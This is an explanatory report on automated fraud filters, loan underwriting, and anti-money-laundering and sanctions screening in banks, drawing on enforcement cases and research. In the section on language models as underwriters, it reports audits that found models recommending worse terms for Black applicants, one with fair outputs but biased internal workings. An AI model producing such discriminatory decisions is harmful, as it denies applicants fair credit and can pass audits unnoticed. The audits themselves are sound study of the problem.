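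On 28 September 2020 the bank switched to an automated filter with three indicators. If a claim met any one of them, the bank decided without further investigation that no error had occurred, refused the refund and froze the account. In an internal presentation that month, the bank had acknowledged that telling which claims were fraudulent would require a detailed review of specific accounts, "which given the volume, is unmanageable".

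Some customers who had reported a theft therefore lost access to the rest of their benefits, and their frozen accounts could not receive new payments. People went weeks or months without money, and some faced eviction or had their cars repossessed. The bank also ran the filter over old claims in California and took back refunds it had made on more than 11,000 of them.

Customers could reach staff after long waits, but those staff generally couldn't release the money. Until March 2021, the bank sent most Californians with frozen accounts to the state's benefits agency to prove their identity again. That agency had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week in July 2020, and in August it answered and resolved 1% of calls. The bank made exceptions only for people whose complaint of hardship reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer or the press. From 18 March 2021,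 the bank replaced freezes with blocks, which customers could lift by proving their identity to the bank itself. But it kept refusing claims based only on the filter's result until 8 June, by which time it had wrongly refused about 188,000 claims this way.

The bureau found that the bank had acted unfairly and abusively and had broken Regulation E. It imposed a $100 million penalty and ordered compensation, including for harm caused by the freezes. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, added a $125 million penalty (OCC, 2022). Bank of America agreed to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying the findings.

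The CFPB's order bars the bank from refusing a claim or freezing an account "solely based on the results of an automated fraud filter". This ban applies only to unemployment benefit cards. The order requires the bank to consider all relevant information, but it doesn't require a person to make every decision. Software could do some of this, such as comparing the place of a withdrawal with the customer's address. The bank was at fault because neither its staff nor its software checked anything beyond the three indicators.

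The OCC ended its order in June 2026 (Hill, 2026, *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*). The CFPB's separate order lasts until at least July 2027 unless the bureau ends it early, as it did in a similar case. In 2023 it ordered U.S. Bank to pay $20.7 million for freezing benefit cards in the summer of 2020, according to Banking Dive. The bank said it froze the cards to prevent fraud after a 40-fold increase in the state benefits it had to distribute. The CFPB terminated that order in September 2025, noting that the bank had paid its penalty and compensated customers (CFPB, 2025).

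### Wells Fargo's faulty filter

The CFPB's *Consent Order* against Wells Fargo (December 2022) covered improperly frozen deposit accounts as well as car loans and mortgages. The bureau found that the bank had frozen more than a million accounts because a faulty automated filter flagged deposits as possibly fraudulent. Customers lost access to all of their money at the bank for an average of at least two weeks, although the bank could have responded without harming them.

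Wells Fargo agreed to pay a $1.7 billion penalty and more than $2 billion in compensation. Those sums cover all the conduct in the order, so they don't show what the freezes alone cost. More than $500 million of the compensation, including overdraft fee refunds, was for deposit account holders. Wells Fargo (2025) announced on 28 January 2025 that the order had ended.

### Penalties for letting fraud through

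Regulators also punish the opposite error, responding too slowly to fraud. In October 2018 the FCA fined Tesco Bank £16.4 million over an attack two years earlier, in which thieves used customers' debit card details to take £2.26 million in 48 hours. Within hours, the bank's software was automatically texting customers about suspicious activity, and their calls alerted staff. But staff emailed the team that could change the fraud rules instead of phoning the person on call, and 21 hours passed before they made contact. The team had the authority to stop the fraud, but the bank's procedures failed to get the warning to it in time. The team's first attempt to block the payments did not work, and it took several more hours to notice.

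In December 2024 America's CFPB sued Bank of America, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and the operator of the payment network Zelle for allowing fraud to spread on the network. The bureau dropped the case in March 2025, according to Protect Borrowers' *CFPB Pending Enforcement Actions Memo* (2025), so it ended without a ruling. Within three years, two of those banks had faced action both for blocking too many honest customers and for missing fraud. *CFPB Dropped Enforcement Actions July 2026 Update* (2026), a tally by the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, counts 47 cases that the bureau has dismissed or terminated under its current leadership. American banks therefore have less reason than in 2022 to expect a federal penalty for either error.

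## Loan approvals: automatic decisions, referrals and overrides

A lender has more time to review a decision than a fraud team, because no money leaves until the lender approves the loan. If the software's result is inconclusive, an underwriter can spend an hour or a day on the application. The main drawbacks are the extra work for the underwriter and the wait for the applicant.

### How the software reaches a decision

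Automated underwriting software assesses an application and either decides whether to lend or recommends a decision. For the hospital porter's £8,000 car loan, it might run the checks below. As in the earlier example, the lender approves applications that score 620 or above, refuses those below 580 and refers the rest.

| Check | What it tests | The porter's result | What a different result could lead to |
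|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rules | Fixed requirements, such as a minimum age | He meets them | Refusal, whatever his score |
| Credit score | The risk that he will default | 605, a risk of about 2.7%, so the software refers him | Approval at 620, refusal at 579 |
| Affordability | Whether his income covers the repayments | £200 a month is 10% of his take-home pay, and the limit is 12% | A smaller loan, or refusal |
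| Conditions | What he must do before he gets the money | Supply his employment contract | No payment until he supplies it |

A good result on one check doesn't cancel a bad result on another. An applicant with an excellent score may already owe so much that he can't afford another repayment. A failed check doesn't always lead to refusal. The lender could still offer the porter about £7,200 based on his old pay, for instance.

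### Desktop Underwriter

The best-documented system of this kind is Desktop Underwriter (DU), owned by Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from American lenders. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, economists at Rice University and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, report that lenders used DU or the equivalent system from Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae's main rival, for about two-thirds of the American mortgages they made in 2023. That share includes many loans the lenders did not sell directly to either company.

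DU gives the lender one of four recommendations, which Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* lists.

| Recommendation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Approve/Eligible | The risk is acceptable and the loan meets Fannie Mae's other rules |
| Approve/Ineligible | The risk is acceptable, but the loan breaks another rule, such as a limit on its size |
| Refer with Caution | The risk is too high for approval through DU |
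| Out of Scope | DU can't assess this kind of loan |

Fannie Mae's *Refer with Caution* (2019) attributes a referral to the "layering and degree of risk factors", so several moderate weaknesses can together lead to one. A small deposit might be acceptable from someone with large savings, but not from someone with no savings and recent missed payments. To measure affordability, lenders divide the borrowers' total monthly obligations by their total monthly income, as Fannie Mae's *Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2025) explains. A couple who earn $6,000 a month and would owe $1,800 on the new mortgage and $600 on other debts have a ratio of 40%.

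According to *Refer with Caution Recommendations*, a guide for home buyers, a lender can respond to a referral by refusing the loan, correcting any wrong data and running DU again, or underwriting the loan manually. If the data were right, Fannie Mae won't accept the loan as a DU loan, so the underwriter can't simply overrule DU and has to reassess the whole application under separate rules for manual underwriting.

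She then examines the borrower's stake in the property, credit history, savings and regular income, and considers how the risks combine. *Module 2*, a training text on DU, shows that the software evaluates the same things. The underwriter's advantage is the evidence she can gather about them. She might find that a debt on the credit report belongs to someone else, or that the overtime on a payslip has since stopped.

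When DU recommends approval, the lender must still confirm that the applicant's information is accurate and complete, and it must make the final decision itself. Fannie Mae warns that the documents DU specifies may not be enough for every borrower. DU also produces "potential red flag" messages to help staff find inconsistencies. Fannie Mae's *Accuracy of DU Data, DU Tolerances, and Errors in the Credit Report* (2019) requires the figures given to DU to match the loan as it closes, so a recommendation based on the wrong income does not protect the lender.

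### Overrides and second looks

An underwriter might approve an applicant below the cutoff after confirming a pay rise missing from the software's data, or refuse one above it after hearing from the employer that the applicant's contract ends next month.

Lenders can judge approvals below the cutoff by waiting to see who repays. Suppose a lender made 500 such loans in a year to borrowers whose scores implied a default risk of 8%, and recorded the underwriter's reason for each loan.

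| Reason for approval | Loans | Defaults the scores predicted | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed pay rise | 200 | 16 | 8 |
| Long-standing customer | 200 | 16 | 14 |
| "Other" | 100 | 8 | 15 |

The underwriters were right to give weight to pay rises. How long a borrower had been a customer added little to the score, and the loans with no stated reason did much worse than the software predicted. The lender should compare loans approved below the cutoff with their predicted risk rather than with its average loan, because even well-chosen ones may default more often than average.

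Refusals above the cutoff leave no repayment record, so the lender can check only whether the underwriter's reasons were true and relevant.

A lender should also compare override rates between groups of applicants. Suppose its underwriters approve 15% of the white applicants who fall just below the cutoff but only 7.5% of the Black applicants with the same scores. If the recorded reasons show that more of the white applicants supplied proof of a pay rise, the lender needs to find out whether the underwriters asked both groups for it. This comparison is harder in the United States, where the law bars lenders from collecting characteristics such as race from applicants for loans other than mortgages. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, therefore had to rely on estimates of borrowers' race and gender, which it warns may understate the disparities.

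A second look is another review of an application that the lender is about to refuse. In the earlier example, correcting the porter's score turned a refusal into a loan worth an expected £400 to the lender. If a second look costs £40, the lender breaks even when one refusal in ten contains an error worth that much. A second look is most likely to be worthwhile near the cutoff, where a small correction can change the decision. The South African trial described earlier suggests that some applicants near the cutoff are wrongly refused. But a lender that reviews only its refusals will not find its wrong approvals.

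### Earnest's undocumented overrides

Earnest Operations, an American student loan company, shows how both overrides and automatic rules can go wrong. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports that the company agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle claims that its lending broke consumer protection and fair lending laws. Earnest denied the allegations, and because it settled, no court tested them.

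The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes underwriting in three stages. The first two were screens that included "knockout rules", which automatically refused anyone who missed a fixed requirement. The third was a risk score. The models recommended whether to lend and at what interest rate.

Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to a recommendation. In practice, until 2018 individual underwriters could override the models on approval and price. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no policy on how to balance them, and Earnest had no set practice for recording exceptions. An underwriter could give better terms to someone who worked at a top law firm, even if the model's score corresponded to a higher rate. Some applicants with similar finances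 got different outcomes.

The attorney general also objected to the software. Until September 2017, one model used the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college, and was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. Until June 2023, a knockout rule refused non-citizens without a green card before they had submitted a full application, so no underwriter could consider whether they could repay.

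The attorney general also alleged that Earnest trained its refinancing model on arbitrary choices by staff, then designed another model partly or wholly to copy the resulting decisions. A lender that trains a model on its underwriters' past decisions as if they were correct will automate their mistakes, which will remain even if the lender later removes the underwriters.

American lenders must explain refusals, but staff had trouble doing so. They chose reasons from a menu that omitted some factors the models used. Sometimes the software produced no specific reason, and an employee with no insight into the model had to work out why it had refused the applicant.

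Under the settlement, Earnest may keep using both models and underwriters. Every year, it must test its models and knockout rules for unfair effects and review underwriters' decisions. It must also put controls on overrides. For each application, it must store the inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used the prediction, the decision, the price and, if the applicant took the loan, the repayment history. With these records and the underwriter's reasons, a lender can make the comparisons described above.

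### Software against underwriters on car loans

Ordinary lending records make it hard to compare underwriters with software, because underwriters usually get the harder cases. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) avoided this problem by studying a large car lender that randomly assigned applications to underwriters or software. The sample contained 140,000 applications (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020 working paper).

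The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' loans and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The 6.8% is relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 loans from the underwriters defaulted, about 93 of every 1,000 from the software would. The software's loans also carried higher interest rates, so borrowers did not necessarily benefit.

On simple, low-risk loans, the software and the underwriters did about equally well. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters did much worse, while the software's results stayed fairly stable. The difference was also greater at thresholds where the underwriters' interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. For example, an underwriter whose pay depends on the number of loans she approves has a reason to approve a borderline application.

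Indarte (2021), discussing the paper, asks whether the software did better because it had better incentives or because it processed information better. A lender could correct bad incentives by changing how it pays underwriters, but that wouldn't help them combine 30 facts about an applicant. The experiment compared two separate ways of underwriting, so it doesn't show how an underwriter would do if she could see the software's recommendation and override it.

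### Giving staff discretion over a model

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested that kind of discretion in trade credit, where suppliers let business customers buy goods and pay later. The 428 lenders in the study were suppliers with an average of more than 7,000 customers each. They subscribed to Credit2B, a company whose neural network scored customers from 0 to 100 on how likely they were to pay on time. Credit2B used the score to recommend a credit limit for each customer.

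At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider that started at the recommended limit. These lenders could move it up or down to reflect their "expertise and private information". The other half saw only the recommendation, and neither half knew about the experiment. Most lenders needed a Credit2B report to get a loan approved within their own firms, and moving the slider changed the figure in that report. Some lenders could already depart from the recommendation, so the experiment compared more discretion with less.

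The lenders with sliders increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than the others. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, moving credit towards customers with lower scores without lending more in total. Despite this shift, their rate of payment defaults fell by 13% more than the other lenders' over the next two months. Their customers' average credit score from Experian, an outside firm, rose by two to three points more on a scale of 100.

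The benefit came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. Discretion did not detectably improve results for listed companies or for private companies that used social media. Among customers with many competing suppliers, it made payment worse. Orders grew by 68% more at the lenders with sliders, so lenders may have accepted that risk to win business. The order data did not show which customers accounted for the extra growth.

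The number of lenders makes these results look firmer than they are. Costello and colleagues followed payments for only two months, and they counted a default when a payment went from current to as little as one day late. They had not registered their plan in advance, which raises the risk of finding a pattern by chance when splitting customers into groups. However, a separate machine-learning analysis also found that lenders used the most discretion with similar groups. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board, which the paper discloses.

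### Which loans need a person's judgement

The results of the car loan and trade credit experiments seem to conflict on hard cases, probably because the staff had different information. An underwriter reading a complex car loan application often has the same file as the software, and more complexity gives her more to misjudge. A supplier, by contrast, may learn things from visiting a customer's premises or hearing about its next big order before that information reaches a database.

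Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese company's loans to small businesses. Until 2020, people made the decisions. An AI model then decided alone until mid-2023, when loan officers took over again, guided by the model's recommendations, according to the presentation *The value of Man in AI and Man*. The officers added more profit when they used "soft" information, facts that don't fit easily into a standard data field. They added less when their interests conflicted with the company's.

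*AI-assisted Lending*, a discussion of the study, lists the soft information found in the officers' written comments: business prospects, family support, referrals, and explanations for lawsuits or uneven cash flow. An explanation for a lawsuit can be valuable because the software may record only that the lawsuit exists. But the officers did not use soft information at random, so the loans where they relied on it may also have differed in other ways.

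*Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's advice than when they accepted it automatically.

Lenders may also need underwriters when the economy changes suddenly. Training data from ordinary years doesn't include a pandemic in which people lose their jobs while governments send them money. Khoei's *When Models Fail* uses the COVID-19 shock to examine this risk in American car lending. It finds large differences in how much lenders automate, which would be hard to explain if software were always the better choice. An underwriter may notice the change before there are enough defaults to retrain a model, but may also overreact to it.

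For small consumer loans with complete files, software does about as well as people on easy applications and better on risky ones, so there is little reason for a person to review every one. A person is more useful when a small firm has few public records, when the applicant's data are wrong, or when the file shows a problem but not its cause. Even then, commission or pressure to win customers can cancel the benefit of human review.

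### Discrimination by people and by software

Some of the strongest evidence that automation can reduce discrimination comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, the American government's pandemic loans to small businesses. Private lenders decided which firms to serve but bore no credit risk, so fear of default can't explain whom they turned away. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with high racial animus. When traditional banks automated their loan processing, their lending to Black-owned firms rose.

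Howell and colleagues report that differences in how firms applied, their existing bank relationships, their performance and their fraud rates did not fully explain these results. They identified the removal of human bias as one cause, but automation also made small loans cheaper to process and let banks reach customers farther away. The finding applies less directly to ordinary loans, for which the software must also predict who will repay and can make unequal errors.

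In 2018 and 2019, mortgage lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) used confidential application data and found that most of the gap between minority and white applicants reflected risk factors such as lower credit scores and larger debts. A gap of one to two percentage points remained after accounting for these factors.

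Bhutta and colleagues then used the recommendations of automated systems such as DU, which do not take race into account. If minority applicants still get worse recommendations after researchers adjust for all the risk factors in their data, the software must be using information that the researchers lack. Underwriters may have that information too. The researchers found that such information explained at least part of the remaining gap, so the effect of biased underwriters was probably smaller than one to two points.

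Other research suggests a larger role for people. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found that minority borrowers had less access to mortgages than otherwise identical white borrowers, even with the same bank and loan officer. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* reported that in earlier data, from 2009 to 2015, in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. The 6% is relative, so a 10% rejection rate would become 10.6%. All these estimates depend on how well researchers can identify comparable applicants, and Bhutta and colleagues had the advantage of seeing the software's own recommendations.

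Software does less well on price. The title of the NBER article indicates that minority borrowers paid more even when an algorithm set the rate. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* links automated underwriting to smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* found racial and gender disparities in the prices set by an online lender's model, although the model used neither race nor gender. A model that used both could reduce the disparities, but American law would treat that as discrimination. Making the model's predictions more accurate is a lawful alternative. A lender that audits only its approval rates would miss disparities in price.

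### Language models as underwriters

A lender could also ask a language model to read an application and recommend a decision. None of the 13 European banks in the ECB's workshops used generative AI for credit scoring, so the audits below test a use that is possible but probably not common. In these audits, researchers usually give the model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's race, which they state directly or suggest through a name.

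*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tested several generations of language models from three leading developers on data from real mortgage applications. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and the gaps were wider on riskier loans. Bowen and colleagues were still reporting this pattern when they presented the work in January 2026.

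Telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals but cut the average gap in interest rates by only 60%, according to National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*. A lender that used this instruction would still need to check the rates it offered.

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) tested five models. Given a short prompt, the Llama 3.1 models and Mistral v0.3 produced racial gaps in interest rates at least as large as the 0.131 percentage points that Popick found among real borrowers in 2022. On a $300,000 mortgage, a 0.131-point gap comes to about $390 a year in interest. Adding income and other financial details to the prompt generally narrowed the gaps, but four of the five models still had larger gaps than Popick found after adjusting for similar details.

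Newer models may do better. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) audited mortgage decisions with 1,500 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount and other risk details, but one used a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. The paper reports fair decisions but bias in the models' internal workings. Such a model would pass an ordinary audit, but a change to the prompt or the model might bring the bias into its decisions.

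*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that an audit's setup can affect its result as much as the applicant's group does. A lender therefore can't rely on someone else's audit of the same model. It should run paired applications through its own system, with the prompt and documents it will use, and compare approvals and prices. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the prompt or the supplier updates the model.

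## Compliance exceptions: alerts, name matches and policy waivers

A compliance exception can hold up a loan even after the credit model has approved it. Suppose the underwriter is ready to lend to the hospital porter, but his name resembles one on a sanctions list, his driving licence expired last week, and he has been in his job for five weeks when the lender's policy requires six months.

| Kind of exception | The porter's case | Decision needed | Who normally takes it |
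|---|---|---|---|
| An alert that a rule may have been broken | His name resembles a listed one | Is it true, and if so must the firm block or report it? | An analyst, then an investigator, then a senior compliance officer |
| A gap in required records | His licence has expired | Can he supply a valid document, and what may he do until then? | Operations staff, often after the software has asked for the document |
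| A request to depart from internal policy | He has been in the job for five weeks | Is the extra risk acceptable? | A manager with authority over the policy, who should not be the person asking |

An alert raises the factual question of whether the porter is the listed person, which no manager can settle by accepting the risk. A waiver is a matter of judgement, because the lender wrote the six-month rule and may set it aside, though it can't set aside the law in the same way. Software can handle most gaps in records by tracking expiry dates and sending reminders, so staff are needed mainly when a customer can't supply the document.

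Higher-risk cases go to more senior people. Starling Bank, an app-based British bank, tightened its checks on new customers in 2021. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) says identity documents from certain countries then went to a manual exception queue. Politicians and other prominent public figures needed approval from senior managers and the bank's money laundering reporting officer. Customers with damaging press coverage needed approval from senior managers and compliance staff.

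### From an alert to a report

According to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* in its case against TD Bank, banks look for money laundering by running transactions through "scenarios", rules that each search for one suspicious pattern. Suppose a café in New Jersey normally deposits about $3,000 in cash a week, but one week the owner deposits $9,500 in cash on each of four days and wires most of it abroad. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a scenario that looks for repeated deposits just below that amount raises an alert.

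An analyst reviews the alert first, using the account's history and what the bank knows about the business. If the café runs a stall at a four-day festival every summer and its past deposits show the same pattern, the analyst can close the alert and record why. Otherwise the case goes to an investigator, who traces the wires, looks for links to other accounts and searches company registers and news reports. The investigator may ask the owner for invoices but must not reveal that the bank might report her.

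According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) against TD Bank, an American bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules, or that the transactions have no apparent lawful purpose and no reasonable explanation. The café's deposits could meet the second condition even if every dollar came from selling coffee. The bank generally must report within 30 days of detecting the relevant facts.

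As a final quality check, a second reviewer rereads a sample of decisions to see whether the evidence supports them. The sample has to include closed alerts as well as reports, or the bank will miss cases it should have reported.

Delays can defeat the process. In 2018 TD Bank had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts at the first stage and processed fewer than 60% on time, according to FinCEN. The following year, after a senior executive raised concerns, the head of the global anti-money-laundering team proposed to "identify opportunities to scale back review or investigative rigor". Accounts can also stay open after a bank files a report. Between 2018 and 2021, TD customers received more than $5 billion while investigators' requests to close their accounts were pending. TD admitted the facts in its guilty plea but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings.

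### What AI does at each stage

AI can rank alerts, close some of them, gather evidence and draft reports. AML Watcher, a vendor, describes software that escalates strong matches at once, gives weaker ones a lower priority and closes the weakest with a written reason. The company also says in its marketing that analysts make the final compliance decisions, which can't be true of the alerts the software closes automatically.

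If staff eventually read every alert, ranking changes only the order in which they read them. If they don't, the lowest-ranked alerts stay unread, which has the same effect as closing them but leaves no record of a decision. Either way, the bank needs random checks like those on cleared payments.

*AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* describes a 2025 prototype that gathers evidence. An analyst asks a question in ordinary language, and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, searches a database of customers and the links between them. The model is instructed to rely only on that database, avoid speculation and point out missing information. It may not always follow these instructions, but the analyst can see which searches it ran. If an answer mentions a transfer and the model never searched the transfer records, the analyst has a reason to doubt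 the answer.

AI can also search the news for signs that a customer is involved in crime. In *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) built an agent that searches the web, reads what it finds and gives each person a risk score. They tested it on politicians, people on official watchlists, sanctioned people and clean names from academic sources. Separating these groups is easier than telling an ordinary customer from a convicted fraudster with the same name, which is the problem that troubles banks most.

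A language model can also turn the file into the narrative section of a suspicious activity report. The investigator then has to check each statement against the records, because a transfer the model invented could lead the police to the wrong person. A fluent draft can also hide a gap in the investigation, such as a failure to ask the café owner about the festival.

Little independent evidence shows how well agents handle bank alerts. *AMLBench* (2026) tests a related task, tracing money across blockchains after real incidents. It runs an agent based on GPT-6 Astra once on each of 24 cases, with a limit of 50 rounds of searching and decision-making. On the largest case, the Bybit incident, which has about 2.62 million transfer records, it compares four OpenAI models, running each three times. It measures both how many relevant transfers the agent finds and how many of those it includes in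 its final answer. The difference matters because a reviewer may see only the final answer.

Every case in *AMLBench* starts from a known incident, so the agent does not have to decide whether anything suspicious happened. A bank's agent would face mostly innocent customers, and the bank would need to know how often the agent accused them or closed a case it should have reported.

### Why sanctions lists match so many customers

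Names are poor identifiers because many people can share one, and a name first written in Arabic or Russian can have several English spellings. A bank that accepts only exact matches will miss listed people, so its software also accepts near matches, which is called fuzzy matching.

Even a tiny rate of chance matches creates a lot of work, because the software compares every customer with every listed person. With 3.5 million customers and a list of 3,088 people, there are about 10.8 billion pairs. When Starling rescreened about 3.5 million customers in February 2023, it received roughly 48,000 alerts, or one for every 225,000 pairs. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 8,000 hours.

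An analyst who rules out a match records the deciding detail, such as a date of birth, and the software can then stop flagging the same pair every day. That record should lapse when the list or the customer's details change. Starling had to update its system so that it wouldn't miss a match after such a change. If the customer is the listed person, the bank must freeze the assets or refuse the business, as the sanctions require, and tell the authorities.

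Software could also make more use of context. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) points out that when friends ask "Which Stephen?", the answer is usually something like the school he went to, never his tax number. A language model could use similar facts to distinguish a hospital porter from an arms dealer with the same name. OpenSanctions supplies sanctions data, so it would benefit if banks wanted more of these details.

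### Language models against fuzzy matching

Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, tested language models on this task. Both work at the Federal Reserve Board, but the views in the study are their own. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from American sanctions lists and paired each with an identical copy, an unrelated entry, a reworded version, and a similar entry that referred to something else, for a total of 2,756 pairs. GPT-4o helped write the close variants, which the researchers checked in small batches.

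One of their examples shows why fuzzy matching struggles. A common method counts the single-character changes needed to turn one name into another. Turning "NPC International" into "NVC International", a different company, takes one change, while turning it into "N.P.C. Int'l", the same company, takes 12. Removing punctuation and expanding abbreviations before comparing the names can reduce this problem, and the researchers did this for the fuzzy methods.

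They tested a larger and a smaller language model from each of four developers. Each model scored every pair from 0 to 100. The first two rows below compare the models with the best fuzzy method, averaged over cutoffs from 80 to 95.

| | Larger language models | Smaller language models |
|---|---|---|
| False matches | 92% fewer | 80% fewer |
| True matches found | 11% more | 11% more |
| Time for 400 comparisons (fuzzy methods: 0.007 seconds) | 180 seconds | 135 seconds |

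If a fuzzy method raised 1,000 false matches on names like these, the larger models would raise about 80. But they were more than 10,000 times slower. At their average speed, comparing one customer with 3,088 listed names would take 23 minutes, compared with about a twentieth of a second for a fuzzy method. The study did not estimate what the slower matching would cost or how much staff time the models would save.

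Allen and Hatfield therefore propose using the language model only for doubtful pairs. The software accepts exact matches and pairs with a fuzzy score above 98, rejects those below 45 and sends the rest to the language model. This works like a referral band, with a model in place of the reviewer. This method cut the larger models' average time by 45% with no loss of accuracy, and using only the fastest model halved the time again. The researchers chose the two cutoffs from results on their own test data, so a bank would have to set its own.

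The study has several other limits. It tested no personal names, so it doesn't show how the models would handle the porter's match. All ten countries in the sample use the Roman alphabet, while the most common original languages on the American lists include Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. Half of the test pairs were true matches, but in live screening almost none are. The language models' scores also clustered near 0 and 100, which makes the choice of cutoff less important but means a bank can't rely on middling scores to identify the cases a person should check.

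Vendors claim more than the evidence supports. AML Watcher cites the study as confirmation that language models do better "at high volumes", but the study did not test performance at high volumes. Oracle's *Enhanced Name Matching for Sanctions Screening* (2026) describes a new feature that uses generative AI to extract a full name and match it as a unit. Previously, Oracle's software matched each part of a name separately, such as "David", "Mark" and "Smith". Oracle claims that the feature significantly reduces false matches but gives no figure.

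### How many alerts are false

The official American figures cover suspicious activity reports but not the alerts that banks closed without filing one. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier.

Private estimates of the false-alert rate disagree. Facctum, a vendor, says 85% to 95% of alerts are false and 1% to 5% lead to reports. It calls these ranges verified but attributes them only loosely to industry studies and regulators. An industry survey by Liminal reports that a quarter of banks have a false-alert rate above 40%, which implies that most are at or below 40%. Both are unlikely to be right unless they define a false alert differently. A bank might count every alert that does not lead to a report, or only those the first analyst closes.

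Facctum's figures also give too wide a range to be very useful. If each report began with one alert, 4.8 million reports would imply between 96 million and 480 million alerts a year. Most alerts are probably false because money laundering is rare, but no exact percentage is very reliable. A closed alert also doesn't prove that the customer was innocent, because the analyst may have been wrong.

### How useful the reports are to investigators

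Official data on the reports themselves are better. The US tax authority's criminal investigation arm began 11.7% of its fiscal 2025 investigations because of a Bank Secrecy Act filing (IRS, 2026). According to FinCEN, 89.3% of those filings were suspicious activity reports, so about one investigation in ten started with such a report.

Other figures are weaker evidence, although they look more impressive. In nearly 80% of the tax investigations, the main subject was associated with a suspicious activity report, but investigators may have found the report after opening the case. Two-thirds of the main subjects also had a currency transaction report, which a bank must file for any cash transaction above $10,000, even if nobody suspects wrongdoing.

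FinCEN also lists about 20,000 suspicious activity reports that included subjects of FBI investigations in five crime programmes, roughly 0.4% of the reports filed in a year. This share understates the reports' use, since other agencies search the same database and a report may become useful years later. In a survey of about 1,400 users, 91% of those who query the data found it valuable, but FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the results less useful.

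These figures show that some reports help solve crimes, but not whether investigators would lose much if banks filed half as many. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) calls for better information on how effective federal efforts are. Anthony (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accuses FinCEN of breaking the law by withholding data needed to evaluate the system.

A reviewer who never learns whether a report was useful also has little chance to improve, like the passport officers who rarely learned of their mistakes. In March 2025 the tax investigators launched a programme to give banks feedback on their reports.

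### Starling Bank screened 39 names out of 3,088

A reviewer can check a possible match only if the software raises an alert. From July 2017 to January 2023, Starling's software compared individual customers only with people on the British sanctions list who had UK citizenship or residency. The FCA found that this covered 39 of the 3,088 people listed, or about 1%. At least one listed person opened an account.

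The fault should have been easy to notice. For the last seven months of that period, the system produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers. Starling did not track the number of alerts, and it had no formal method for testing the system and no record of any tests. Someone could have entered the name of a listed person with no British links and seen that no alert appeared.

Starling also screened payments with a tool designed for screening customers, and it did not screen every international payment. When Starling later reviewed almost four million past payments, it got 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments, and found some potential breaches.

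The FCA fined Starling £29 million in 2024, after a 30% discount for settling. The fine also covered 54,359 accounts that the bank opened for high-risk customers after agreeing in 2021 not to do so. The engineers who had to change the software didn't know about the agreement. Starling Bank (2024) accepted the findings and apologised.

### TD Bank left out most of its transactions

Starling's screening failed because of a faulty setting, but TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, chose not to monitor most of its transactions. From about 2011 it excluded transfers between TD accounts, most cheques, and domestic electronic transfers such as payroll and bill payments. Between January 2018 and April 2024, its software did not monitor 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, according to the Department of Justice. These transactions were worth $18.3 trillion, though many carried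 little risk.

Some of TD's monitoring was very unlikely to work. In 2020 it added Zelle payments to two existing scenarios that flagged more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers within five days. Suspicious Zelle payments were usually much smaller than those thresholds, and personal customers could send no more than $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days. The bank nevertheless told its regulator that it was monitoring Zelle.

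Cost was a main cause. Senior managers wanted a flat budget, and for high-risk countries they approved only changes to the alert limits that would not increase the number of false alerts. A fall in false alerts can therefore mean that the software has improved or that the bank is checking less.

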